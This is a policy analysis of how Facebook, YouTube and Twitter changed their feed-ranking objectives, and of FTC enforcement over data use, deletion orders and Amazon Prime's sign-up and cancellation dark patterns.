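Staff took a long time to agree on these steps. In April 2019 an employee posted evidence that political figures were exploiting angry reactions. In November, a study found that "angry", "haha" and "wow" reactions were more frequent on political misinformation, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine content than on other political and health content. In January 2020 Facebook lowered the weight of all the reactions but kept them equal, because staff were wary of ranking one emotion above another. The overhaul approved in September gave "love" and "care" two points, "haha", "wow" and "sad" one point, and "angry" zero.

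The Washington Post reported in October 2021, based on the leaked documents, that Facebook's data scientists found users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence after the last cut, while their activity on Facebook did not change. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* also reports that lowering the weight limited the spread of low-quality content, and adds that users disliked seeing angry reactions on their own posts. This is evidence of outcomes, although it measures what people saw rather than how they fared.

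The effect may have been small. In a sceptical response to the coverage, Reason (2021) pointed out that people used "love" about 25 times as often as "angry". The formula also still counted comments, so a post that started a fight could still rank well. A former Facebook employee interviewed in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* said that many of the leaked posts were off-the-cuff remarks by people with no part in the decisions. The evidence for the weights is stronger because it comes from proposals and launch notices.

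Facebook was less willing to change its treatment of reshares. The formula boosted a post if the software predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would share or comment on it. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made this change in spring 2020. Rosen (2021) writes in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* that the phase-out for political content began in late 2019. But when staff proposed in April 2020 to extend the change to other subjects, Zuckerberg was open only to a test. The team's leader, Anna Stepanov, wrote in a memo that Facebook would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

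The two decisions suggest that staff could remove a harmful signal when doing so did not reduce activity, but that a possible loss of activity was enough to stop a wider fix.

### The emergency measures of 2020

For the 2020 US presidential election, Facebook prepared 63 temporary changes to its feed, which staff called "break the glass" measures. The public knows the details of only twelve, from a leaked memo by staff of the congressional committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) explains these twelve. Jackson helped write the memo.

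One measure reduced a post's distribution in proportion to the software's confidence score for hate speech or incitement, so a score of 70% cut distribution by 70%. Another demoted posts with keywords about voter fraud, and others demoted publishers with low scores for news quality. These measures constrained the feed, which continued to predict and reward engagement with everything else.

Facebook dropped the voter-fraud measure on 30 November, restored it after the attack and ended it again in late January. It withdrew the measures on hate speech and incitement in early December and brought them back in January. An Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) described an internal spreadsheet listing as many as 22 measures that the company had rolled back at some point after the election. Frances Haugen, the former product manager who leaked the documents, said Facebook did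 this "to prioritize growth over safety". Rosen, then the company's vice president of integrity, wrote that it had turned some measures off gradually as warning signs such as user reports returned to earlier levels, and had kept many until the inauguration.

Each explanation may be right for different measures. Facebook ended some restrictions on groups after an internal study found that they reduced harm but greatly slowed the groups' growth, which supports Haugen's explanation. It apparently kept others, including a rule against recommending groups less than 21 days old.

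*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) later estimated the combined effect from data on how often users saw links to news sites. Untrustworthy sources' share of those views fell by around 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021. This drop affects how to interpret an experiment that other academics ran with Meta during the election. They gave randomly chosen users a feed in order of posting, and reported that the ordinary ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than this one. Readers could take this to mean that Facebook's normal algorithm protected people from misinformation.

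Suppose the chronological feed contained 100 units of untrustworthy content and the ranked feed 59. If the emergency measures had cut the ranked feed's amount by 24% throughout the experiment, that feed would have contained about 78 units without them (59 ÷ 0.76). The normal algorithm would then have shown 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, about half the published reduction of 41%. This is only an illustration, because the measures and the experiment did not fully overlap and the two groups of researchers defined untrustworthy content differently. An independent observer of the original project told Science that the researchers had not widely discussed the changes, though Facebook had announced them publicly, as Courthouse News reported. The experimenters stand by their results.

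*The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) found that misinformation spread more slowly than other political content around the election, partly because of periods of aggressive moderation. Lazer told Northeastern Global News that the emergency measures had "pretty dramatic effects" but that nobody could say which of them mattered. Facebook had made many changes at once and had not published the dates or effects of most of them.

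### YouTube's clicks, watch time and surveys

*On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021), by YouTube engineering executive Cristos Goodrow, gives the company's account of two changes to its ranking objective. In 2012, YouTube began to rank by watch time instead of clicks, and views immediately dropped by 20%. It accepted the loss because it thought watch time was a better sign of value. Later it added surveys in which viewers rate a video from one to five stars, and it counts time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watch time". Few viewers respond, so a model trained on the responses predicts how the others would have rated the videos, and the ranking uses those predictions.

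YouTube's surveys add an explicit signal to the ranking objective, much like the "worthwhile" verdict in the earlier example of two videos. YouTube has not published how much weight it gives them, so outsiders cannot tell how often the surveys change the ranking.

The best-known change came in January 2019, when YouTube said it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, meaning videos that came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were fake miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and false accounts of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Human evaluators judged sample videos against written guidelines, and YouTube trained software on their judgements to find similar videos and recommend them less. The change was a constraint, like Facebook's emergency measures, and the videos stayed on the site, where people could still reach them through search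 or a subscription.

In December 2019 YouTube announced that Americans were spending on average 70% less time watching such videos through recommendations from channels they did not subscribe to. Marc Faddoul, Guillaume Chaslot and Hany Farid found a smaller improvement in *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (2020). They collected about eight million recommendations over 15 months, starting from more than a thousand news and information channels, and used software to identify conspiracy videos. Recommendations of conspiracy videos fell steeply until spring 2019 and then partly recovered, ending about 40% below their level when YouTube first announced its changes.

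The two figures are compatible. YouTube measured viewing time among real users and decided for itself what was borderline. The audit counted recommendations made to a visitor who was not logged in, and did not measure whether anybody watched. Together they support the conclusion that YouTube substantially reduced these recommendations, though the audit casts doubt on whether the full early improvement lasted.

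It is harder to say whether this spared many people from radicalisation. Critics had feared that recommendations led ordinary viewers step by step to extreme videos. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reviews later studies, which found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. Annie Chen and colleagues (2023), for example, tracked the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020 and found that viewing of extremist channels was concentrated among people who already held resentful views. But they collected their data after YouTube's change, so the result could mean either that the danger had always been exaggerated or that the change had worked.

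### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Smitha Milli and colleagues designed their 2025 study of Twitter to separate what people engage with from what they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed, along with the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

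The researchers reported differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers ordinarily vary. Tweets in the engagement-ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, or by 0.75 if only political tweets counted. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 in each case. Users liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06, but on politics, the subject critics most complain about, they liked the ranked tweets less, by 0.18.

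Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed ordered by users' answers. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten of roughly twenty. Anger, sadness and partisanship all fell, but nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side declined, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A feed that follows people's stated wishes can therefore still show them less disagreement. This matters for regulators because the European Commission has asked for greater use of explicit signals.

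The simulation could only reorder about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter's algorithm had already picked, and the study could not observe how people would adapt to such a feed over months. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reported a related result after the company had changed owner and name. It compared the personal values of 715 American users, such as caring or tradition, with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm amplified were negatively correlated with users' own, at −0.15.

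Replies may explain part of the gap. People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies matched much less well, and Democrats on average replied to posts that went against their values. X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation by experiment, but it resembles the problem at Facebook, where scoring comments at 30 points rewarded people for arguing.

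### Who moved the companies

Facebook's staff have the clearest claim to credit for cutting the angry reaction's ranking weight to zero. They raised the problem before launch, gathered the evidence and wrote the proposals. Newspapers published the leaked documents only in September and October 2021, a year after Facebook had approved the change, so that coverage cannot have caused it. Fear of bad publicity may still have helped. According to a July 2020 document, the team asked communications staff whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable".

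Publishers supplied early evidence, since Facebook's data scientists cited Peretti's complaint in their own memo. Advertisers' influence is much less certain. More than a thousand companies joined an advertising boycott over hate speech in July 2020, the same month as the final proposal on emoji weights, but neither Metz nor Canal Meio reports a connection between the two.

Many large brands withdrew from YouTube in 2017 after their ads appeared beside extremist videos, and YouTube responded mainly by tightening its rules on which videos could carry ads. It changed its recommendations later, after a year of critical reporting. Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, had built a tool to track what the site recommended, and The Guardian and The Wall Street Journal both drew on Chaslot's work in early 2018. In December 2018 members of Congress questioned Google's chief executive about conspiracy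 videos, and YouTube announced the change the next month. That sequence suggests that researchers and journalists together prompted the change, but without internal records like Facebook's, nobody can rule out that YouTube would have acted anyway.

### Meta's reversals of January 2025

After the attack on the Capitol, Facebook began to reduce political content overall. In August 2021 it announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share a political post. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of feed ranking, said that for sensitive subjects the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. Facebook had refused to promise nearly the same change the year before.

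Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, compared 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations with posts by 21 other pages, such as sports leagues and restaurant chains. Between 2021 and 2024, reactions to news posts fell by about 78%, while reactions to the other pages' posts rose by about the same percentage. The news organisations had not cut back on posting, so changes to the ranking are the most likely cause. Low-quality sources lost the most, but reliable ones also lost heavily. Some users may have welcomed the result, since users had told Facebook in surveys that they wanted less politics, but reaction counts don't show whether they did.

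On 7 January 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that Facebook would go back to ranking political posts from accounts people follow much like any other content, using signals such as likes and views. Meta would also replace its fact-checking programme in the United States with notes written by users. This affected ranking too, because Facebook had shown a post to fewer people once fact-checkers rated it false, and the new notes do not reduce a post's reach.

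Talaga and colleagues found that reactions to news then rose, especially for low-quality sources. But the recovery had begun around the November 2024 election, and their data end on 13 February 2025, so they cannot say how much of it the announcement caused or whether it lasted.

No one had ordered Meta to adopt these measures, and it needed no one's permission to withdraw them. The withdrawal was also a response to outside pressure. Republican leaders had been complaining to Facebook about its ranking since at least June 2018, when they raised it at a meeting that Kaplan attended. Zuckerberg called the 2024 election "a cultural tipping point", and when a reporter asked Donald Trump whether Meta was reacting to his past threats, he answered "Probably". Public pressure can push a feed towards or away from what its users want, depending on who has the most influence over the company at the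 time.

Voluntary changes seem to last longer when they do little harm to the company's business. Facebook kept its rule on new groups after the election but dropped restrictions that slowed the growth of groups. It may also have kept the zero weight for angry reactions, which caused no measured drop in activity, but Meta does not publish its current weights.

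## The Federal Trade Commission's orders on data use

Unlike Facebook's voluntary changes, an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can bind a company for 20 years. The FTC has imposed two orders on Facebook, both about personal data. Ranking systems depend on this data, so an agency that controls it might also control what the systems are optimized for.

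### Why a first violation often brings no fine

The FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the FTC's (2025) summary of its powers, a practice is deceptive if it involves a material claim or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, and unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and the practice's benefits do not outweigh that injury.

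Deception is easier to show when a company has made a promise, because lawyers can compare the promise with what the company did. A company that tunes its feed for watch time breaks no promise if it never said what the feed was for. The FTC could call such a feed unfair, but it would have to prove the injury and weigh it against the benefits. This helps explain why its cases against Facebook concerned what the company told users about their data rather than how it ranked posts.

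A company that settles a first case usually signs a consent order, in which it accepts duties without admitting liability. The FTC Act generally provides no fine for the original conduct, but once the order is final, the company owes a civil penalty for each violation of it. Some other statutes allow penalties for a first violation, including the law on children's online privacy and the law on online subscriptions that the agency used against Amazon. The FTC can also demand information without accusing anyone, as it did with makers of companion chatbots in 2025.

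### The 2012 order and Cambridge Analytica

The first case against Facebook began in 2011. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (Chopra, 2019) recounts the charges that Facebook had made public some information users had marked as private, such as their lists of friends, and had said that apps would receive only the data they needed when they could reach nearly all of users' data. The order, which became final in August 2012, required Facebook to stop misrepresenting its privacy practices and to get users' consent before overriding their settings. Facebook also had to run a privacy programme and hire an outside firm to assess it every two years.

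Facebook kept sharing data in much the same way. An app could collect information about the friends of anyone who installed it, even if those friends had limited their posts to friends. The FTC (2019) alleged that four months after the order became final, Facebook removed a notice about this from its main privacy settings page. In April 2014 the company announced that it would end the practice, but told developers of existing apps they could continue for another year. According to the agency, some apps still had access in June 2018.

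A personality quiz on Facebook gathered data in this way for Cambridge Analytica, a British consulting firm that built psychological profiles of voters. Smalley (2026) reports in *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling* that as many as 87 million users were affected. The FTC opened its investigation in March 2018, after journalists broke the story. By then, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers had been assessing Facebook's privacy programme for years. The order had produced a programme and regular assessments, but users' data still went to people they had not chosen, much as Edelman's theory of symbolic compliance would predict.

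### The $5 billion settlement

In July 2019 the FTC voted 3–2 to settle with Facebook for $5 billion, and a federal court approved the terms in April 2020. The penalty was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue and 23% of its profit. The Congressional Research Service's *Unfair or Deceptive Acts or Practices (UDAP) Enforcement Authority* notes that the agency sought this penalty for violations of an existing order.

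The new order runs for 20 years and mostly prescribes a process:

1. Before Facebook launches or changes a product, it must review the privacy risks and record them, along with the safeguards it chose and those it rejected.
2. Compliance officers combine these records in a quarterly report for Mark Zuckerberg and the outside assessor.
3. Zuckerberg and the compliance officers separately certify every quarter that the programme complies. A false certificate exposes them to civil and criminal penalties.
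4. The assessor reports every two years, and must rely mainly on its own evidence instead of management's assurances. The FTC can remove it.
5. A committee of independent directors meets the assessor every quarter without management present.

A few terms limited the use of data directly. Facebook could no longer target ads using phone numbers that people had supplied for account security. It needed consent for uses of facial recognition that went well beyond what it had already disclosed, and it had to cut off app developers who could not justify their need for data.

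### The dissents and the majority's reply

Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, the two Democratic commissioners, voted against the settlement. Chopra argued that the violations followed from Facebook's business model. Advertisers pay Facebook to influence what people do, so it earns more if users stay longer and take more of the actions that advertisers want, and more data helps it achieve both. The order did not change this incentive, and it let Facebook decide how much data to collect as long as the company documented the decision. Chopra compared this to ordering carmakers to write down the pros and cons of seatbelts instead of fitting them.

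He made a similar complaint about the assessor, who had to judge whether the programme was effective without a benchmark. For example, Facebook was planning to integrate Messenger, WhatsApp and Instagram, and the order would require it to describe the risks of doing so but not to reduce them to any particular level.

Slaughter objected that the order did not restrict how Facebook collected or used data, according to MIT Technology Review's *Forget the fine we should have taken Facebook to court*. "I fear it leaves the American public vulnerable," Common Dreams (2019) quoted her as saying. The MIT Technology Review article also pointed out that Facebook's share price rose when news of the fine leaked.

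The majority largely conceded the point about data. In *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons and Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips*, Simons, Phillips and Wilson (2019) replied that Congress should decide how much data companies may collect and use, because the FTC Act did not give the agency full discretion to impose such limits. They wrote that the agency "can only get what we can win in litigation" or by negotiation. A court would have ordered remedies only for the violations the agency had proved, and was unlikely to reorganise Facebook's board.

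They also thought a court would have imposed a far smaller penalty. The maximum in 2019 was $42,530 per violation. If each of the 87 million affected users counted as one violation, the total would be about $3.7 trillion, which no judge would award. In the largest comparable case that had gone to court, the satellite television company Dish Network could have been fined up to $727 billion and had to pay $168 million.

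A later case casts some doubt on that forecast. In September 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer law 43 million times over Cambridge Analytica and related promises. The judge set the penalty at $25 billion, five times the FTC's, for a single state. New Mexico sued under its own statute and Meta plans to appeal, so the result does not prove that the FTC would have won as much in 2019.

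In response to the scandal, Facebook promised users a comprehensive investigation of apps that might have misused their data. The judge also found that Facebook knew it could not carry one out, partly because its records were so poor, and called the investigation it did conduct "willfully ineffective".

### The attempt to tighten the order

In May 2023 the FTC proposed new terms for Meta, saying that the assessor had found gaps in the company's privacy programme that posed substantial risks to the public. MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions* reports a further allegation that coding errors in Messenger Kids between 2017 and 2019 let children communicate with people their parents had not approved.

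According to Next TV's *FTC Proposes Banning Facebook from Monetizing Youth Data*, the proposal would let Meta collect data from people under 18 only to provide its services or for security, and would bar it from profiting from that data even after they became adults. Kelley Drye, a law firm critical of the plan, adds in *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data* that Meta could not use the data to target ads or to train or improve algorithms. Before releasing any new or modified product, Meta would also need the assessor's written confirmation that its privacy programme had no material gaps.

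Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the assessor's findings justified the further restrictions the FTC proposed for Meta. WSGR Data Advisor's *Round Three FTC Proposes Further Restrictions on Meta's Privacy Practices* (2023) observed that the agency had redacted the public version so heavily that it was unclear what gaps the assessor had found. American Action Forum's *Biden FTC's Regulation Through Consent Decree* objected that the assessor's report dated from 2021 and was only the first of a series. Still, this assessor reported problems that prompted the agency to act, which journalists had to do before Cambridge Analytica.

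Before addressing the proposal's merits, Meta went to court, arguing that only the judge who had approved the settlement could change it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2023) held that it had no jurisdiction over the agency's proceedings, and the FTC (2024) then concluded that it had the authority to modify consent orders. In May 2025 an appeals court reversed the district court's decision and sent the case back for the judge to consider Meta's objections. Randolph (2025), in *United States v. Facebook, Inc.*, wrote for the court that the detailed terms had been part of the judge's order.

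Meta's lawyer has since told the judge that his court has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. The limits the FTC proposed in May 2023 to protect minors' data have not taken effect, and users who were 15 then are now adults.

### Deleting the algorithm

The FTC can also take the more drastic step of requiring a company that wrongly obtained data to delete both the data and any model or algorithm trained on it. Otherwise a company could delete photographs it should never have used and keep the software trained on them. The agency included this requirement in its 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, and later imposed it on companies whose products it could still affect.

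Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company told users it would not apply facial recognition unless they switched it on, although it was on by default for most users, who could not turn it off until April 2019. Everalbum also used faces from users' photographs to develop recognition software for business customers. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, ran a weight-loss app for children called Kurbo and, according to the agency, collected children's data without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches and that staff followed, searched or accused innocent customers.

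| Company and year | What it had to delete | Fine | What happened to the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Face data used without consent, photos from deactivated accounts, and models trained on users' photos | None | Continued with a newer model |
| WW/Kurbo, 2022 | Children's data collected without parental consent, and models built with it | $1.5 million | WW closed the app |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Customers' images, and models built with them | None | Five-year ban on facial recognition for surveillance |

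WW paid a fine because it had allegedly broken the children's privacy law, which allows one for a first violation.

Everalbum is the clearest example of a deletion order that protected people from having their photographs exploited but didn't stop the company from rebuilding the same function with other data. By the time of the settlement, the company had closed the Ever app and renamed itself Paravision. It continued to sell facial recognition, and said that its latest model, released in September 2020, used no data from Ever's users. If the problem had been the system's purpose, deletion would only have delayed the harm.

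WW closed Kurbo, which removed the function, but it may have done so for commercial reasons, and the public settlement did not identify any particular algorithm that WW had to destroy. The Rite Aid order is stronger because it banned the use of facial recognition as well as requiring deletion. But Rite Aid had stopped using the system in 2020 and closed its last stores in 2025, so nobody will learn whether it would have brought facial recognition back.

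The companies had to confirm deletion to the FTC in sworn statements. Anyone who signs a false statement takes a serious risk, and the agency can demand records if it suspects a statement is false. But no public technical check confirms that the old models are gone, or that engineers did not use them to help build their successors.

### Twitter's security phone numbers

Twitter had been under an FTC order since 2011 because of lapses in its data security. In May 2022 it agreed to pay $150 million for violating that order. It had asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts, then let advertisers match these details against their own customer lists. More than 140 million people supplied them between 2014 and 2019. The new order barred Twitter from profiting from the data it had collected deceptively and required it to offer ways to secure an account without a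 phone number.

Twitter had ended the practice in September 2019, two months after the FTC forbade Facebook from doing the same thing. That timing fits the majority's prediction that the Facebook order would influence other companies, though Twitter might instead have found the problem in a routine check. Either way, users benefited because they no longer had to give advertisers a way to find them in order to make their accounts safer, although Twitter could still target ads to them using everything else it knew about them.

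### What limits on data do to an objective

No published study appears to have measured whether Facebook's users had more control over their data after the 2020 order, or whether people were better off after any of the three deletion orders. The assessor's reports could partly answer this for Facebook, but they examine its privacy programme, and the findings that the FTC relied on in 2023 remain largely secret. The argument that these orders act as a check on what systems maximise therefore depends mostly on reasoning about how the systems work.

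The ban on security phone numbers removes one input to a system's predictions about a person. Suppose the feed from the earlier example uses a teenager's history to predict that she will watch video A for 40 seconds and video B for 25. If the company may no longer use her history, it might use average watch times instead, say 30 seconds for A and 32 for B. The feed would then show B first, but it would still rank videos by predicted watch time, regardless of which one she would call worthwhile.

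Limits on data can change a system's objective if they cover the quantity being maximised. A company that could not record viewing time could not train a feed to increase it, and would have to choose another target. The 2023 proposal would partly do this for minors, since it would bar Meta from using their behaviour to train or improve its algorithms. Meta could presumably still show them a feed trained on adults' behaviour to maximise watch time, and sell untargeted ads beside it.

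The same rule could also prevent Meta from giving its feed a better objective. If a teenager's survey answers count as her data, Meta could not use them to train the feed to identify videos that teenagers find worthwhile.

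## The Federal Trade Commission's case against Amazon Prime

The FTC's case against Amazon concerned a business target and the screens Amazon designed to meet it, whereas its orders against Facebook concerned data. Prime, Amazon's subscription for fast delivery, video and other services, costs $139 a year or $14.99 a month. Members shop more often and spend more than other customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion Over Prime Subscriptions*. The FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023) alleges that Amazon judged the department running Prime by the number of subscribers.

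The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023 under the FTC Act and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010. The 2010 law covers online sellers that keep charging customers until the customers object. These sellers must disclose their terms clearly before taking payment details, get the customer's informed consent, and offer a simple way to cancel. Amazon settled in September 2025 without admitting most of the allegations. Much of the detail about Amazon's screens and internal debates therefore comes from the FTC, although the agency quotes Amazon's own documents at length.

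### Signing up

Most new members started with a free trial that Amazon offered them at checkout. Before shoppers without Prime could pay, Amazon showed them a page they could not skip. In 2018 the page had a large orange button labeled "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping". Pressing it enrolled the shopper in a Prime trial, even if they then abandoned the purchase. To decline, the shopper had to click a less prominent blue link labeled "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". The monthly price and the notice that the subscription would renew were in small print at the bottom.

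One version of the checkout, which Amazon used until 2022, offered Prime before the shopper reached that page:

1. The shopper chose a delivery speed. Amazon had already selected the fastest option, which included a Prime trial, and did not show Prime's price.
2. The shopper chose a payment card. This page did not mention Prime, although Amazon would charge the same card once the trial ended.
3. The shopper met the page with the large button and had to accept or decline the trial.
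4. The final page congratulated anyone who had enrolled, but left Prime's price out of the order total.

On a phone, customers often had to scroll down to see the price and renewal terms. People who wanted only Prime Video, a cheaper subscription, could end up with the full Prime membership unless they found a "Change" button and switched plans.

These are dark patterns, designs that steer people into choices they did not intend. The FTC alleged that Amazon had known since at least 2018 that some customers pressed the coloured button thinking it would only take them to checkout.

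### Cancelling through "Iliad"

Amazon launched its online cancellation process in 2016 and called it Iliad internally, after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. Joining Prime took one or two clicks. Cancelling on a computer took at least six:

1. Open the Prime account page, the eleventh link in the third column of a menu.
2. Press "Manage Membership".
3. Press "End Membership", which led to the first Iliad page and did not end the membership.
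4. Scroll past a summary of the benefits used and press "Continue to Cancel" instead of "Keep My Benefits" or "Remind Me Later".
5. Pass offers of cheaper payment plans and press "Continue to Cancel" again.
6. Choose "End Now", the last of five options on the final page. The others included pausing the membership and ending it at the next billing date.

Many of the links and buttons in the cancellation process took customers out of it without ending their membership. Cancelling on a phone took at least eight clicks.

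Amazon measured Iliad's success by how many cancellations it prevented, according to the FTC. Cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced Iliad, Vice reported, citing internal documents leaked to Insider. That figure compares two periods, so something else may explain part of the fall, and some customers may have welcomed the reminder of what Prime offered. But an internal working group found that some customers left the cancellation process partway through because they wrongly thought they had already cancelled.

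### Clearer designs, tested and withdrawn

Amazon's designers and researchers pressed for clearer sign-up pages, and Amazon tested some. In a 2018 test, a small share of American shoppers saw a page with a button reading "Start your 30-day FREE trial", a plain "No Thanks" link, and the price outside the small print. Sign-ups fell, and the Prime department ended the project. The public version of the complaint omits the size of the fall.

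Two departments with different targets had met that September to discuss the problem. The shopping design department, which Amazon judged partly by how many customer frustrations it removed, favoured the changes. The Prime department controlled the sign-up pages and opposed any changes that would reduce subscriber numbers.

The designers took the dispute to Russell Grandinetti, a senior vice president, in June 2019. A memo for the meeting stated that "customers sign up without knowing they did". Grandinetti told the Prime department to improve the pages "while not hurting signups".

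The department tried again in September 2020. It gave American shoppers a "No thanks" button, showed the price outside the terms and conditions, and put "Prime" or "Free Trial" on the enrolment button. Subscriber numbers fell, and by November Prime was on course to miss its financial goals. In December Neil Lindsay, the executive in charge of Prime, and Jamil Ghani, who worked under Lindsay, made the return to the old design permanent. The next month, Ghani wrote that the abandoned changes had been close to the "minimum bar" for what the team wanted to improve.

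Of these cases, this one has the clearest documentary evidence linking a metric to a design that worked against users. According to a 2020 memo, projects to improve clarity reduce membership to people who meant to join and are therefore "a bad guy to total Prime member balance". Testing reinforced the problem, according to another memo. Staff compared each new design with the existing, confusing page by counting sign-ups, so a clearer page looked like a failure.

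Suppose 1,000 shoppers see the old page and 100 join, 20 of them without realising it. With a clearer page, 78 join, all knowingly. A test that counts sign-ups would show a 22% drop, but the number who joined knowingly fell by only 2.5%, from 80 to 78.

The real tests could not separate these groups as clearly. Some of the lost customers might have joined and been happy with Prime if the price had been less prominent. Lindsay defended the existing process on similar grounds, telling designers that people who joined unknowingly would see how good the programme was and stay. But when Amazon surveyed people who had cancelled, some said they did so because they had not meant to join.

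### How the documents emerged

The FTC first demanded information from Amazon in March 2021. A year later it had received fewer than 9,000 documents, from the files of eight employees Amazon had suggested. Business Insider then published leaked documents about the sign-up and cancellation processes, and the FTC realised that Amazon had not handed over much of the relevant material. The agency made wider demands that spring and summer.

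Amazon also withheld documents by claiming they contained legal advice. One employee wrote that clarity was "a P&C topic", meaning privileged and confidential. In June 2025 the US District Court for the Western District of Washington granted the FTC's request for sanctions over these claims (*Order*, 2025). The FTC had legal powers that auditors and reporters lack, but it needed a leak to learn what to ask for.

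### What the court decided

On 17 September 2025, five days before the trial was due to begin, Judge John Chun ruled on the issues he thought did not need a jury. *FTC Secures Key Pretrial Win In Amazon Prime Dark Patterns Lawsuit* (Morton, 2025) quotes the ruling. Amazon had argued that it disclosed Prime's terms before getting consent to use a customer's payment details for Prime. Based on the order of the screens, Chun found that Amazon broke the 2010 law by collecting those details before it showed the terms, and he wrote that no "reasonable jury" could find otherwise.

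Chun also held that Lindsay and Ghani had authority over the sign-up and cancellation processes, so either could be personally liable for violations proved at trial. The evidence about Grandinetti was mixed, and he left that decision to the jury.

The ruling did not settle the more important allegations, including whether the buttons had tricked millions of people. Courthouse News reported that Chun found competing evidence on whether Iliad was "simple" and on what the law means by that word. The settlement ended the case before a jury could decide.

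### The settlement

Amazon settled on the second day of a trial expected to last 30 days, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025). It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or difficulty cancelling had affected 35 million people. The $2.5 billion total equals about five weeks of Prime's subscription fees, which were $25 billion a year according to the complaint.

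The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025) caps refunds at $51 a person, though the agency called them "full relief". The complaint describes customers who paid for twelve months before calling to object. At the earlier price of $12.99 a month, they would have paid about $156. An even split of the fund among 35 million people would give each about $43.

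Amazon had to send automatic refunds to anyone who joined through one of the disputed pages since June 2019 and used no more than three Prime benefits in any year. People who used up to ten could file a claim. If the payments came to less than $1 billion, Amazon had to extend the automatic refunds to more people until the total reached that amount, but it could keep any money left after that.

The order also sets rules for Prime's screens in the United States for ten years. Amazon must:

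- give shoppers a clear way to decline, without wording such as "no thanks, I don't want free shipping";
- mention Prime on the button that enrols them, and stop stacking that button on a second box that looks like part of it;
- show the price and the automatic renewal on every sign-up page, and disclose all important terms before taking payment details;
- let people cancel by the same means they used to join, through a process that is not difficult, costly, confusing or time-consuming.

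The sign-up rules are specific enough that anyone can check compliance from a screenshot. The cancellation rule is vaguer. It sets no maximum number of clicks and does not ban offers to departing customers, so Amazon and the FTC could easily disagree again about what counts as simple. Edelman's theory of symbolic compliance predicts that a company will use that vagueness to set its own standard.

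Under the order, an independent monitor checks only the refunds, though California Insider reported that it would oversee Amazon's compliance. Amazon itself reports on its screens, in a sworn statement due after one year. The FTC can demand further reports, question staff under oath and pose as a customer. These are strong powers, but nobody outside the agency has a duty to test the cancellation process regularly.

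Under the order, the refund process was to take up most of 2026. Automatic payments were due by 24 December 2025, claim forms went out afterwards, and people had 180 days to return them. The supervisor reports to the court on the refunds every three months. Amazon's first sworn report on its screens was due in September 2026, and the order does not require the company to publish it.

### Which changes came before the settlement

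After the settlement, Amazon said that it and its executives had "always followed the law" (Smith, 2025, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*). Chun had ruled eight days earlier that the company had broken the law. According to California Insider, Amazon also told The Epoch Times that the required terms largely matched the process it had used for several years and meant no additional change.

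The dates partly support that second statement:

| Date | What Amazon did | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Introduced clearer sign-up pages, then withdrew them from December | No FTC demand yet |
| Spring 2021 | Began shortening Iliad in the European Union | First FTC demand, and pressure from EU regulators |
| Late 2022 | Dropped two versions of the checkout | Leak in March, further FTC demands by June |
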